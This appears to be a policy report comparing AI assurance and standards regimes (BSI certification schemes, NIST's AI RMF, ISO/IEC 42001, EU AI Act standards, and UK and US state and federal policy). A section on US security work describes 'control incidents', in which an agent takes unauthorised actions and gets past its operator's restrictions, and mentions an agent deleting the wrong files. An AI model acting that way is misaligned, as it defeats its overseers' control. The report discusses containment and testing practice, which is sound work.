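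The second is for companies that have adapted a large language model, for instance to answer customers' questions. BSI tests whether the outputs are accurate, relevant, safe and reliable in realistic uses. In *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, BSI promises "defined, measurable criteria" but doesn't name them, so a buyer who receives a good result should ask what BSI measured, on how many examples, and what score would have failed.

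In the third, BSI assesses how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, model or module. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* uses the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 as its criteria. BSI can judge whether a company has a sensible process and follows it, but because neither document sets an acceptable level of risk, Westmoor and Eastmoor could both do well with opposite decisions about the same tool. BSI rightly calls this an assessment rather than a certification.

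#### The AI Foundation Framework and the Mark of Trust

BSI (2026) promoted another scheme, the AI Foundation Framework, and its AI Mark of Trust in an August 2026 press release about the World Robot Conference in Beijing. Customers choose from seven modules.

| Module | What BSI checks it against | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | ISO 38507, ISO 23894, NIST's AI RMF | 8 |
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001, "NIST Risk Management Framework" | 33 |
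| Cybersecurity | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Over 90 |
| Privacy | ISO/IEC 27701, NIST's Privacy Framework | 38 |
| Data | ISO 38505, ISO 5259-3 | 81 |
| Resilience | Simulated attacks, including red-teaming; the brochure names no standard | – |
| Performance | Test criteria from eight standards, for tasks such as classification and recognising faces | – |

In the first five modules, staff take three to four hours of online training and assess their own company. BSI then verifies the result and rates the company's maturity. For the performance module, the customer submits its own measurements for BSI to verify. A successful customer receives a report and the Mark of Trust.

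The modules give a small company a starting point, and simulated attacks can reveal faults that an audit of records would miss. But BSI tells customers "You set the target performance levels you want to achieve", so two companies could earn the mark with very different levels of maturity. A buyer should ask which modules the mark covers and read the report. The management module does not replace an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

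It could even complicate an application for one. The module is supposed to show a company what to improve, but under ISO/IEC 42006 a certifier may not give a certification client company-specific advice or carry out a disguised audit beforehand. BSI could reply that the training is generic and that its verifiers identify weaknesses without prescribing remedies. Whether that is enough depends on what the verifiers write in each report.

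BSI also does part of the work for AIUC-1, another organisation's certificate for AI agents. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI audits the company's policies and operational controls, and the scheme combines this audit with attempts to make the agent misbehave. Together, they provide more information about safety than either would alone.

*ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), international guidance on designing schemes for checking AI products, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on it until 3 November. Until it is final, companies designing such schemes have no common model to follow, and buyers will find the schemes' results hard to compare.

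### The British government's plans for the market

The UK government wants more of these services. It calls them assurance, which *Introduction to AI assurance* defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation. Certification is one kind of assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in a British market worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It put the market's potential value at over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI are lowered, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

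Independent firms make up a fairly small part of this market. According to UKAS's summary, the government promised to make assurance a more established profession, define the skills it requires more clearly, improve information sharing and set up an innovation fund. In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow.

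Both plans are meant to grow the market as much as to improve safety, and these goals can conflict. The market grows fastest if audits are cheap and most companies pass. Better-trained assessors would help with the shortage BSI described, but they would still work for the companies they assess.

The government has since changed. The roadmap's web page is now labelled as first published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, but the text is still that of September 2025. The label neither withdraws the policy nor commits the new government to the fund or the rest of the programme.

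### NIST and self-declared claims

A company can say it follows the AI RMF without applying to NIST, showing anyone its records or telling NIST that it uses the framework. It can hire an assessor such as BSI, but the assessor's opinion is not NIST's.

Under this arrangement, a start-up with five employees can use the whole framework without paying for an audit. Staff can be more candid about weaknesses when no certificate depends on their answers, and NIST can revise the text without anyone having to retrain auditors. But a careless company can claim to follow the framework just as a careful one can, and a buyer has no easy way to tell them apart.

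An outside certifier has seen a certified company's records, will return within a year, and can withdraw the certificate. This gives managers a reason to maintain the management system after their initial enthusiasm fades. The company has to pay for the audits and spend staff time preparing for them, which is easier for a large developer than a small one. The public sees little of what the auditors find, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 generally bars certifiers from disclosing information about a client without its consent, apart from a few basic facts.

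A self-declared claim can therefore be more informative than a certificate if the company backs it with evidence. Suppose one developer publishes its risk tolerance, its test results and the risks it could not measure, arranged under the AI RMF's subcategories, while a competitor publishes only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Outside researchers can check the first developer's evidence for mistakes, but for the competitor they have to trust an auditor who may have had about two weeks to do the audit.

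## How do the two approaches compare with international and European standards?

A supplier that sells AI in several countries needs other countries to recognise its certificate, or its own claim to follow a framework. This recognition depends largely on two committees. SC 42 writes international AI standards, and Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes European ones, including those that support the EU's AI Act. BSI takes part in both committees, but NIST has no seat in JTC 21.

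### SC 42 and JTC 21

Dozens of national standards bodies belong to SC 42. A body can join as a participating member, which must vote on drafts, or as an observer, which can comment. Each participating member has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts for as much as China's. But experts write the drafts in working groups long before the vote, and a country that sends twenty experts will shape the wording more than one that sends two.

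CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Danish Standards runs its secretariat, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). The committee adopts SC 42's texts where they suit Europe, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001, and otherwise writes its own. It has published 18 documents and is developing 35 more, according to a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. One published document sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. CEN and CENELEC take population into account in their formal votes, so large countries have more influence than they do in SC 42.

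JTC 21 in effect works mainly for the European Commission, which asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on ten subjects, from data quality to cybersecurity. If the Commission approves a standard written at its request, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The law firm CMS explains that this presumption is rebuttable, so an authority can still ask questions, but the burden of proof shifts in the company's favour.

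This gives a committee of volunteers, many of them from industry, real influence over how the law works in practice. The European Ombudsman has examined how open and inclusive the process is, and in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 has a group that tries to recruit new participants, and the European Trade Union Confederation helps with its newsletter.

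The rush to finish the standards has made the concern more pressing. CEN and CENELEC may skip the final vote on AI standards if the earlier public enquiry goes well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 would then deal with comments from that enquiry in the next version, so a standard could be published with a mistake that a commenter had already correctly identified. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

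### Why BSI still has to adopt European standards

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so BSI could stay a member after Brexit, and it still has to publish each European standard as a national one. BSI did this for one AI standard in July 2026, and the Estonian body did the same in August (EVS, 2026).

Membership suits British exporters, who can work to one text in 34 countries, but BSI gives up some control. Under EU law since 2023, only national bodies notified to the Commission by member states can make the formal decisions on standards that it requests. Under that wording, BSI's experts can help draft a standard for the AI Act, but BSI appears to have no say in whether to adopt it. If the standard is adopted, BSI must publish it as a British Standard, even though the Act does not apply in Great Britain.

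### The three sets of documents side by side

The European column covers two documents. EN 18286, on quality management, is final, and EN 18228, on risk management, is a draft.

| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 and draft EN 18228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help organisations find and manage AI risks | Set requirements for an AI management system | Help providers of high-risk AI systems meet the AI Act |
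| Whose risk counts | People, organisations and ecosystems | The organisation, individuals and societies | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights a system could harm |
| Object judged | The organisation and whichever systems it covers | The organisation | The provider's quality system (EN 18286) and the risks of a particular system (EN 18228) |
| Thresholds | The organisation sets them | The organisation sets them | The provider sets them first, but an authority can reject them |
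| Certifiable? | No | Yes | An auditor can check EN 18286, but the Act requires outside assessment only for some systems |
| Price | Free | Paid in most countries | Paid |
| Legal effect | None by itself, though some US state laws refer to it | None by itself | Presumption of conformity for EN 18286 since October 2026, none yet for EN 18228 |

DIN (2026) sells the German edition of draft EN 18286 from €149.80. That is a lot for a draft, and it is odd to charge for a document that explains how to obey a law. The European Commission has proposed free access to standards written under EU law, following rulings by the European Court of Justice, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

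### Where the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 match

NIST publishes a table, called a crosswalk, that pairs passages of its framework with passages on the same subject in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. These are the main matches and gaps between the two texts.

| Subject | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and responsibilities | GOVERN 1 and 2 | Clause 5, controls A.2 and A.3 | Close |
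| Effects on people | MAP 5 | Impact assessment in clauses 6 and 8, controls A.5 | Close |
| Suppliers | GOVERN 6, MANAGE 3 | Controls A.10 | Close |
| Testing | MEASURE 2, with separate outcomes for safety, security, privacy and fairness | Control A.6.2.4, which leaves the choice of tests open | Partial |
| Residual risk | MEASURE 2.6: within the organisation's tolerance | Clause 6: a manager accepts it | Partial |
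| Internal checks | MEASURE 1.3: regular assessments | Clauses 9 and 10: audits, management reviews and corrections | Partial |
| Switching a system off | MANAGE 2.4 | No specific control | None |
| Written reasons for leaving controls out | No equivalent | Statement of applicability | None |

The documents agree most on how to organise the work. A company that already uses the AI RMF could reuse most of its policies, system descriptions and test results when applying for a certificate, but it would have to add an internal audit programme and a statement of applicability. A certified company that adopts the AI RMF would mainly have to test for more things and plan how to turn its systems off.

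A match in a crosswalk means that both documents cover the same subject, but meeting one may not satisfy the other. The passages on residual risk, for instance, differ in how much they require.

### Risk to objectives and risk to people

Both documents differ more from the AI Act. The Act takes its concept of risk from product safety, where risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, whereas ISO's general approach starts from an organisation's objectives. The Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, which product safety law traditionally leaves out.

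Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It ranks 10,000 people in a year, and a fault drops 200 well-qualified older applicants from the shortlists. The employers still fill their vacancies, and nobody complains because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. The fault has barely affected the company's objectives, but under the Act 200 people have suffered discrimination.

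A company that properly carried out the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 would find the 200 applicants, but a manager could still accept the risk.

Article 9 of the Act leaves less room for that. The text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with this year's changes marked, requires providers to take these steps for each high-risk system:

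1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Estimate those risks, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse.
3. Remove or reduce them through design, as far as technically feasible.
4. Control what remains, and give users the information and training they need.
5. Test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

The remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act gives no figure for this, so the provider makes the first judgement, as Westmoor's board did with its X-ray tool. Under the Act, however, a public authority can disagree and order the system off the market. The provider must also reduce risk as far as feasible, so a company that could fix the ranking fault in a week could not declare 200 unfair rejections tolerable.

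### EN 18286: a quality system for the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the AI Act became law, so the EU could in principle have used it. However, adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully fit the Act's final text. JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286 for Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system.

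In slides for a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026) compares Article 17 with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, and with ISO/IEC 42001. Neither standard covers a strategy for complying with the law, the reporting of serious incidents, or communication with authorities and assessment bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 does have controls on data, but a company can leave them out if it gives a reason. It also requires companies to evaluate their organisation's performance, whereas the Act requires them to monitor each product after sale. BSI describes EN 18286 as an extra layer and not a replacement. That description is fair, but it also benefits BSI, which can sell both standards.

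CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It applies to any sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the EU AI Act. BSI announced the British edition on 23 July. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) states that the standard can help organisations manage risk "whilst providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act".

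That was not yet true, because the presumption begins when the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October 2026, in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. For almost 12 weeks, a customer who bought the standard for its legal effect had a useful guide with no legal status. The claim is now correct within limits. EN 18286 covers the quality system, so a provider that follows it must still show by other means that its product is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions, so the decision is worth reading alongside the standard.

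### EN 18228: risk management, still in draft

JTC 21 is writing EN 18228 to cover the risk management duties in Article 9. BSI released the British draft on 7 May 2026 under its AI committee, ART/1 (BSI, *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*, 2026). EN 18228 is the more important of the two standards for safety because it concerns the dangers of a particular system. A good quality system makes it more likely that a risk assessment is done, and EN 18228 should help determine what a competent one contains.

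No other standard for the Act had appeared in the Official Journal by late October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament updates. A provider can use ISO/IEC 23894 in the meantime, but will not gain a presumption of conformity by doing so.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The Commission first wanted its standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the duties on high-risk systems and cites the late standards and slow national authorities among the reasons.

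| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and some biometrics (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the new duties apply to it can stay there, and its provider can keep selling new copies of the same model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

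Standards also affect who checks a product. A company that makes certain biometric systems may assess them itself if it has applied the harmonised standards in full, and otherwise needs an outside body. Some other product laws offer manufacturers a similar choice. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, manufacturers can choose self-assessment under those laws for a product containing high-risk AI only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, for all the Act's technical requirements. A weak standard could therefore set a low bar and also remove the outside check that might have caught the resulting problems.

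The Commission has not asked for standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers developers to a code of practice, but according to the European Parliament's note, only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity.

### The X-ray tool under each regime

Under the AI RMF, Westmoor hospital tests the tool on its own patients' images, and nobody outside the hospital has to approve the tolerance it chose.

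Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor examines the records of the company that makes the tool. Only 20 of the 1,000 urgent images in the company's test set came from bedside machines, and the auditor may or may not question that.

If the company sells to hospitals in the EU, the AI Act will almost certainly class its tool as high-risk, because software that sorts patients' X-rays by urgency is a medical device that needs outside assessment. The Act requires test data that represents the people the system is meant to be used on. A test set with only 20 bedside images out of 1,000 would be hard to defend when a fifth of urgent cases come from bedside machines. The company must also state the tool's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of patients. The body that assesses the tool as a medical device would check the AI requirements in the same procedure.

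The European regime is the strictest of the three for this tool, but the company has until August 2028 to comply. If the company launches the tool before then and doesn't change the design, it may never have to comply. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's duties where medical device law already protects patients equally well, and has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

### How NIST influences international texts

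NIST has no vote in ISO, but it can influence what SC 42 writes in three ways. The oldest is sending staff to join the American delegation. They bring NIST's measurement work, and committees tend to listen to people with testing experience.

The second is the zero draft, a preliminary text that NIST writes using ideas from the public and gives to a standards body as a starting point. NIST began piloting this process in 2025, and early topics included testing AI systems and documenting datasets and models. The standards body can rewrite the text or ignore it, but its committee members are mostly volunteers with other jobs, so they are likely to use a draft that already exists. This gives NIST influence over which questions the committee considers first and which it leaves out.

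An advantage of zero drafts over the usual process is that anyone can read them for free and comment without joining a national committee. They could also save months early on, when a new group has agreed on little more than a title.

The third is NIST AI 100-5, a federal plan for global engagement on AI standards released in July 2024. It lists terminology, testing methods and risk management among the subjects that NIST considers both urgent and ready for standards, while other subjects need more research first. The plan favours standards that rest on sound science and set performance goals without dictating a design. This is good advice, since a poor test can stay in use for years once a committee has made it a standard.

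The plan also encourages American experts to take part and American agencies to work with other governments. Its technical aims are hard to reconcile with CAISI's later task of securing US dominance of international standards. A delegate from Kenya or Brazil may reasonably wonder whether a zero draft is offered to help or to gain influence.

### One set of standards, or several?

The first argument for convergence is that it would reduce duplicated work. Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool needs 2,000 labelled images to test it, and a radiologist takes five minutes to label each one. Labelling would take about 167 hours, or 500 hours if three markets required different test sets, with little gain in safety. A shared test could serve all three. The AI Standards Hub lists one candidate, IEC 63524, which covers methods for testing AI software that analyses lung images.

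Small companies stand to gain most from common standards, because they cannot employ a compliance team for each market. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, and call harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Common standards also help buyers compare products from different countries. A limited number of people understand both AI testing and committee procedure, and spreading them over rival committees makes every standard worse.

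Europe's experience supports this. More than three years passed between the Commission's request and the first citation, which helped delay a safety law by 12 to 16 months. If the EU had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 with a short annex on Article 17, providers could have started much earlier.

But it would have been the wrong standard for the harder task of judging whether a given product endangers people, because it is about running an organisation. An annex on incident reporting is easy to write, but no annex could change that focus. The countries in SC 42 also disagree about privacy, policing and free expression, so a text they can all support will usually describe a process without setting limits, and a country that wants firmer protection has to add it separately.

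Variety also has a practical use, because nobody yet knows which rules work best. If every country adopted the same flawed method, there would be nothing to compare it with. Other countries can copy the EU's duty to test on representative data if it catches faults that certification under ISO/IEC 42001 misses, or decline to adopt it if it mostly produces paperwork.

Whether standards should converge depends on the subject. Definitions, test methods and record formats are good candidates, because a miss rate means the same thing in every country. How much risk the public should bear is a political decision, and there is no strong reason for countries to decide it the same way. The EU is already combining texts where it can. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a device maker can work through one document.

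Rivalry between Europe and the United States may hinder even the easy part. EUbusiness reported that when the Commission proposed its new rules on standards in October 2026, its executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said Europe must set the rules "rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere". The proposal is meant to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and to coordinate the EU's position in international bodies. American officials also want to lead those bodies, and both sides will send their drafts to SC 42.

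## How do governments steer this guidance and give it legal force?

Governments influence AI guidance at two stages. During drafting, officials can choose the subjects, pay for the work or ask for changes. After publication, lawmakers and public buyers can put anyone who ignores the guidance at a disadvantage. The US government has strong control over drafting at NIST because NIST is its own agency. The British government has less control over BSI, but it can bypass BSI when it wants a standard quickly.

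### What Congress and presidents told NIST to do

Congress asked for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to legal notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces parts of the US Code. Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework, update it periodically, and define aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, security, privacy, fairness and bias.

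In October 2023, President Biden used *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) to direct NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF on generative AI and guidelines on testing powerful models. NIST produced the Generative AI Profile and its guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, in response.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. He later called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The repeal did not withdraw anything NIST had already published, but it ended the instruction to continue the work, which may be one reason AI 800-1 is still a draft.

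In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST has not yet issued a revised framework, so the 2023 text still stands. The recommendation applies most clearly to GOVERN 3, a category that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk.

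Removing those references would not affect the parts of the AI RMF on testing a system or switching it off. It could still have some effect on safety, because a more varied team is more likely to ask about people the developer forgot, such as Westmoor's bedside patients. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) advises that companies may have to supplement the framework if they want to keep managing the risks NIST removes from it. But NIST can't drop fairness and bias altogether, because Congress named both in the 2020 act, which only Congress can change.

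The same plan also added safety work. NIST cites it as the reason for the November 2026 report on AI incidents. The deletions alone therefore give too bleak a picture of what the White House has asked for.

### From safety to security

NIST's AI Safety Institute began work under Biden. In a strategy published in May 2024, it aimed to advance the science of AI safety and address risks including threats to individual rights, public safety and national security.

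The institute had begun to change direction before it was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. When the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute CAISI in June, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new tasks focused on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI.

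The titles of two executive orders show the same shift, from "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI under Biden to "Innovation and Security" in Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent move from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

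NIST has a small part in the June order. The research service lists nine tasks and names NIST in one, a voluntary framework under which companies disclose their models to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the classified tests that determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then choose to give the government 30 days to examine such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who will pay for some of the new work.

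The NIST centre still works on safety. With the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for "control incidents". In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past its operator's restrictions. The term does not cover an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instruction. Under these practices, developers limit what an agent can reach, build ways to stop it quickly, and strengthen its containment before they let it resume.

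AI 800-1 left that danger out, even though the body that wrote it had "Safety" in its name. The centre has therefore added one of the most serious safety problems while moving away from fairness and individual rights. The change of name is a fairly poor guide to which subjects gained or lost attention.

### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), the order that gave the centre its third name. He told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), this covers letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording until someone amends them.

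The legal definition also stayed the same. The order defines SI as what the 2020 act calls AI, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, copied the statutory definition into its *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) and replaced "Artificial" with "[Super]".

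Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The deadline was 28 November. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published on 6 December, still gives the old definition.

NIST complied quickly. By the day after the order, it had retitled its 2017 topic page on AI *Super intelligence*, although the page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". The new draft on adversarial machine learning kept its title and the keyword "artificial intelligence", but NIST describes it as covering "SI systems". Drafts that NIST started later may use the new term in their titles, as the one on "SI-driven uplift" does.

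This makes NIST's documents easier to misread, though it doesn't change what a developer should test or how. Outside the government, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect far beyond any human's, so readers could take a report of an "SI control incident" to mean that such a machine has escaped. In NIST's usage, the incident may involve an ordinary coding agent that deleted the wrong files.

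Wiley also warns of problems if federal wording diverges from that in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. This has started to happen, since California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", as Giella reports, and ISO's titles have not changed. A company that cites both NIST and ISO in a contract would benefit from stating that the two terms mean the same thing.

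### How the British government influences BSI

The British government influences BSI through an annual grant, its representatives' comments on drafts, and documents it sponsors, such as the specification for automated vehicle trials. No minister can order BSI to delete a reference from a standard. BSI couldn't delete one from ISO/IEC 42001 alone either, because the text belongs to ISO and IEC.

It also supports the AI Standards Hub, which opened in October 2022. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, leads the Hub with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. As Britain's measurement institute, the laboratory is a closer counterpart to NIST than BSI is. The Hub runs a free database of AI standards, along with training, research and events.

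The Hub helps small companies and consumer groups learn which standards exist and which are still open to comment. But it mostly describes standards rather than reproducing them, so users still have to buy those that BSI sells.

### How a government code became a European standard

The British government wanted a standard on AI security and wrote the first version itself. In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles range from designing a system with security in mind to disposing of its data and models properly. The code uses "shall" and "should" as a formal standard does, which made it easy to convert into one.

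The government took the code to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. Companies, universities and governments can join ETSI without going through a national body such as BSI. Within three months, ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, which kept the 13 principles and divided them into 72 provisions. By January 2026, ETSI had turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223.

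| Stage | Document | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | UK code of practice | The British government |
| April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | ETSI's members |
| By January 2026 | ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI's members, with a vote by national standards bodies |

The ETSI process was much faster than ISO's usual three years because members began with a complete text that the government had already put out for consultation. NIST's zero drafts use the same approach, but ETSI's starting text came from a ministry with a policy to promote.

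Parts of a similar code have already become law. In 2018 the government published 13 guidelines for the security of internet-connected consumer products, such as baby monitors. ETSI turned them into a standard, and since April 2024 British law has imposed rules based on three of them, including a ban on easily guessed default passwords. A manufacturer can meet those rules by following the relevant parts of the ETSI standard. The AI code could also become law, though publishing it as a standard does not commit Parliament to legislate.

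The AI code is important to the government, but it covers only security. A chatbot could meet all 13 of its principles and still give a user dangerous medical advice, because such advice is not a security failure.

### Is BSI better protected from politics, and from industry?

BSI is better protected from politics than NIST. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Washington renamed its own institute four months later, but the British government did not change BSI's catalogue. To change an ISO standard in that catalogue, a government has to persuade committees in dozens of countries, which can take longer than a minister stays in office.

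That protection is limited because ministers choose which standards the law cites and which ones public bodies require in procurement. A government can ignore a BSI publication it dislikes, and can also take its own draft to ETSI.

BSI is more exposed to industry influence than NIST, because companies supply many of its committee members, buy its standards and pay the BSI group for certificates. NIST also relies heavily on companies' comments, but it doesn't need to sell them anything, and its own scientists write its guidance.

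However, NIST's protection from industry depends on who is president. Stanciuc reports that Trump posted a copy of the "super intelligence" order that six technology leaders had also signed, including Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Signatures on a change of name are weak evidence about NIST's technical work. But if a president is close to the companies, political pressure on NIST may be the same as pressure from industry.

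Political interference at NIST has the advantage of being publicly visible. The Action Plan lists the subjects to be removed, and readers can compare the old framework with the new one when it appears. A company expert who persuades a committee to drop an awkward requirement leaves much less evidence.

### State laws that mention the guidance

In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard can gain a presumption of conformity. American states have used a range of looser arrangements.

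| Law | Status | What it says about standards |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205, 2024) | Postponed to 30 June 2026; lawmakers took up a narrower replacement that spring | Following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 is part of a defence |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 149, 2025) | Took effect on 1 January 2026 | Following NIST's Generative AI Profile is part of a defence |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Took effect on 1 January 2026 | The largest developers must publish how they take account of recognised standards |

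#### Colorado

The 2024 text of Colorado's act covers systems that help make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers and users of these systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Employers and other users also need a risk management programme, and the act names the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as guides to what is reasonable.

Following one of those documents is not a complete defence. In the earlier invented example, software that ranks job applicants wrongly drops 200 older people. To use the defence, its maker would have to find the fault through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, fix it, and show that it otherwise complied with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework.

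NIST chose not to set a pass mark for the AI RMF, so a court would have to set its own to decide whether a company had complied. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be easier to produce as evidence, so a law like this creates business for certifiers even though it doesn't require a certificate.

Given the postponement and the plans for a replacement, the defence may never take effect as Colorado first wrote it. A company that intends to rely on it should check which text now applies.

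#### Texas

The Texas act is narrower. It bans building or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as to encourage people to harm themselves or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework, and discovers its violation through an internal review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the penalty is up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure.

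The defence may rarely matter. Worse results for one group do not by themselves show an intention to discriminate, so the fault that dropped the 200 older applicants would probably not break the Texas act. A company that did intend to discriminate would struggle to show that it had followed NIST's advice on managing harmful bias.

Both states' laws refer to the latest version of NIST's document, so lawmakers do not have to amend them whenever the guidance changes. However, this also means that a NIST revision can change the defence in Texas without a vote by Texas lawmakers. If NIST removes passages at the White House's request, companies could qualify for the defence by following a weaker text.

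#### California

SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and agreed industry best practices.

California lets developers choose which standards to use, but it can enforce a developer's written promise to follow voluntary guidance such as NIST's. Suppose a developer writes that it uses NIST's advice on uplift to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test for one release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

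This gives developers a reason to promise little, because one that writes only that it "considers relevant standards" has almost nothing to violate. The duty to publish limits this problem, since journalists and competitors can compare a vague framework with a precise one. Unlike the AI RMF, SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk. It sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if the incident arises in certain ways, such as through a model's help with weapons.

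#### Can Washington override the states?

In an executive order of December 2025, Trump set out a policy for a national AI framework, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot itself override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

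In July 2025, Arnold & Porter doubted that the administration had the means to free companies from state and local rules. A year later, the Congressional Research Service still described federal requirements for testing advanced models as proposed legislation and a discussion draft. But the threat of a lawsuit may lead a state to soften a law, even if the lawsuit would fail.

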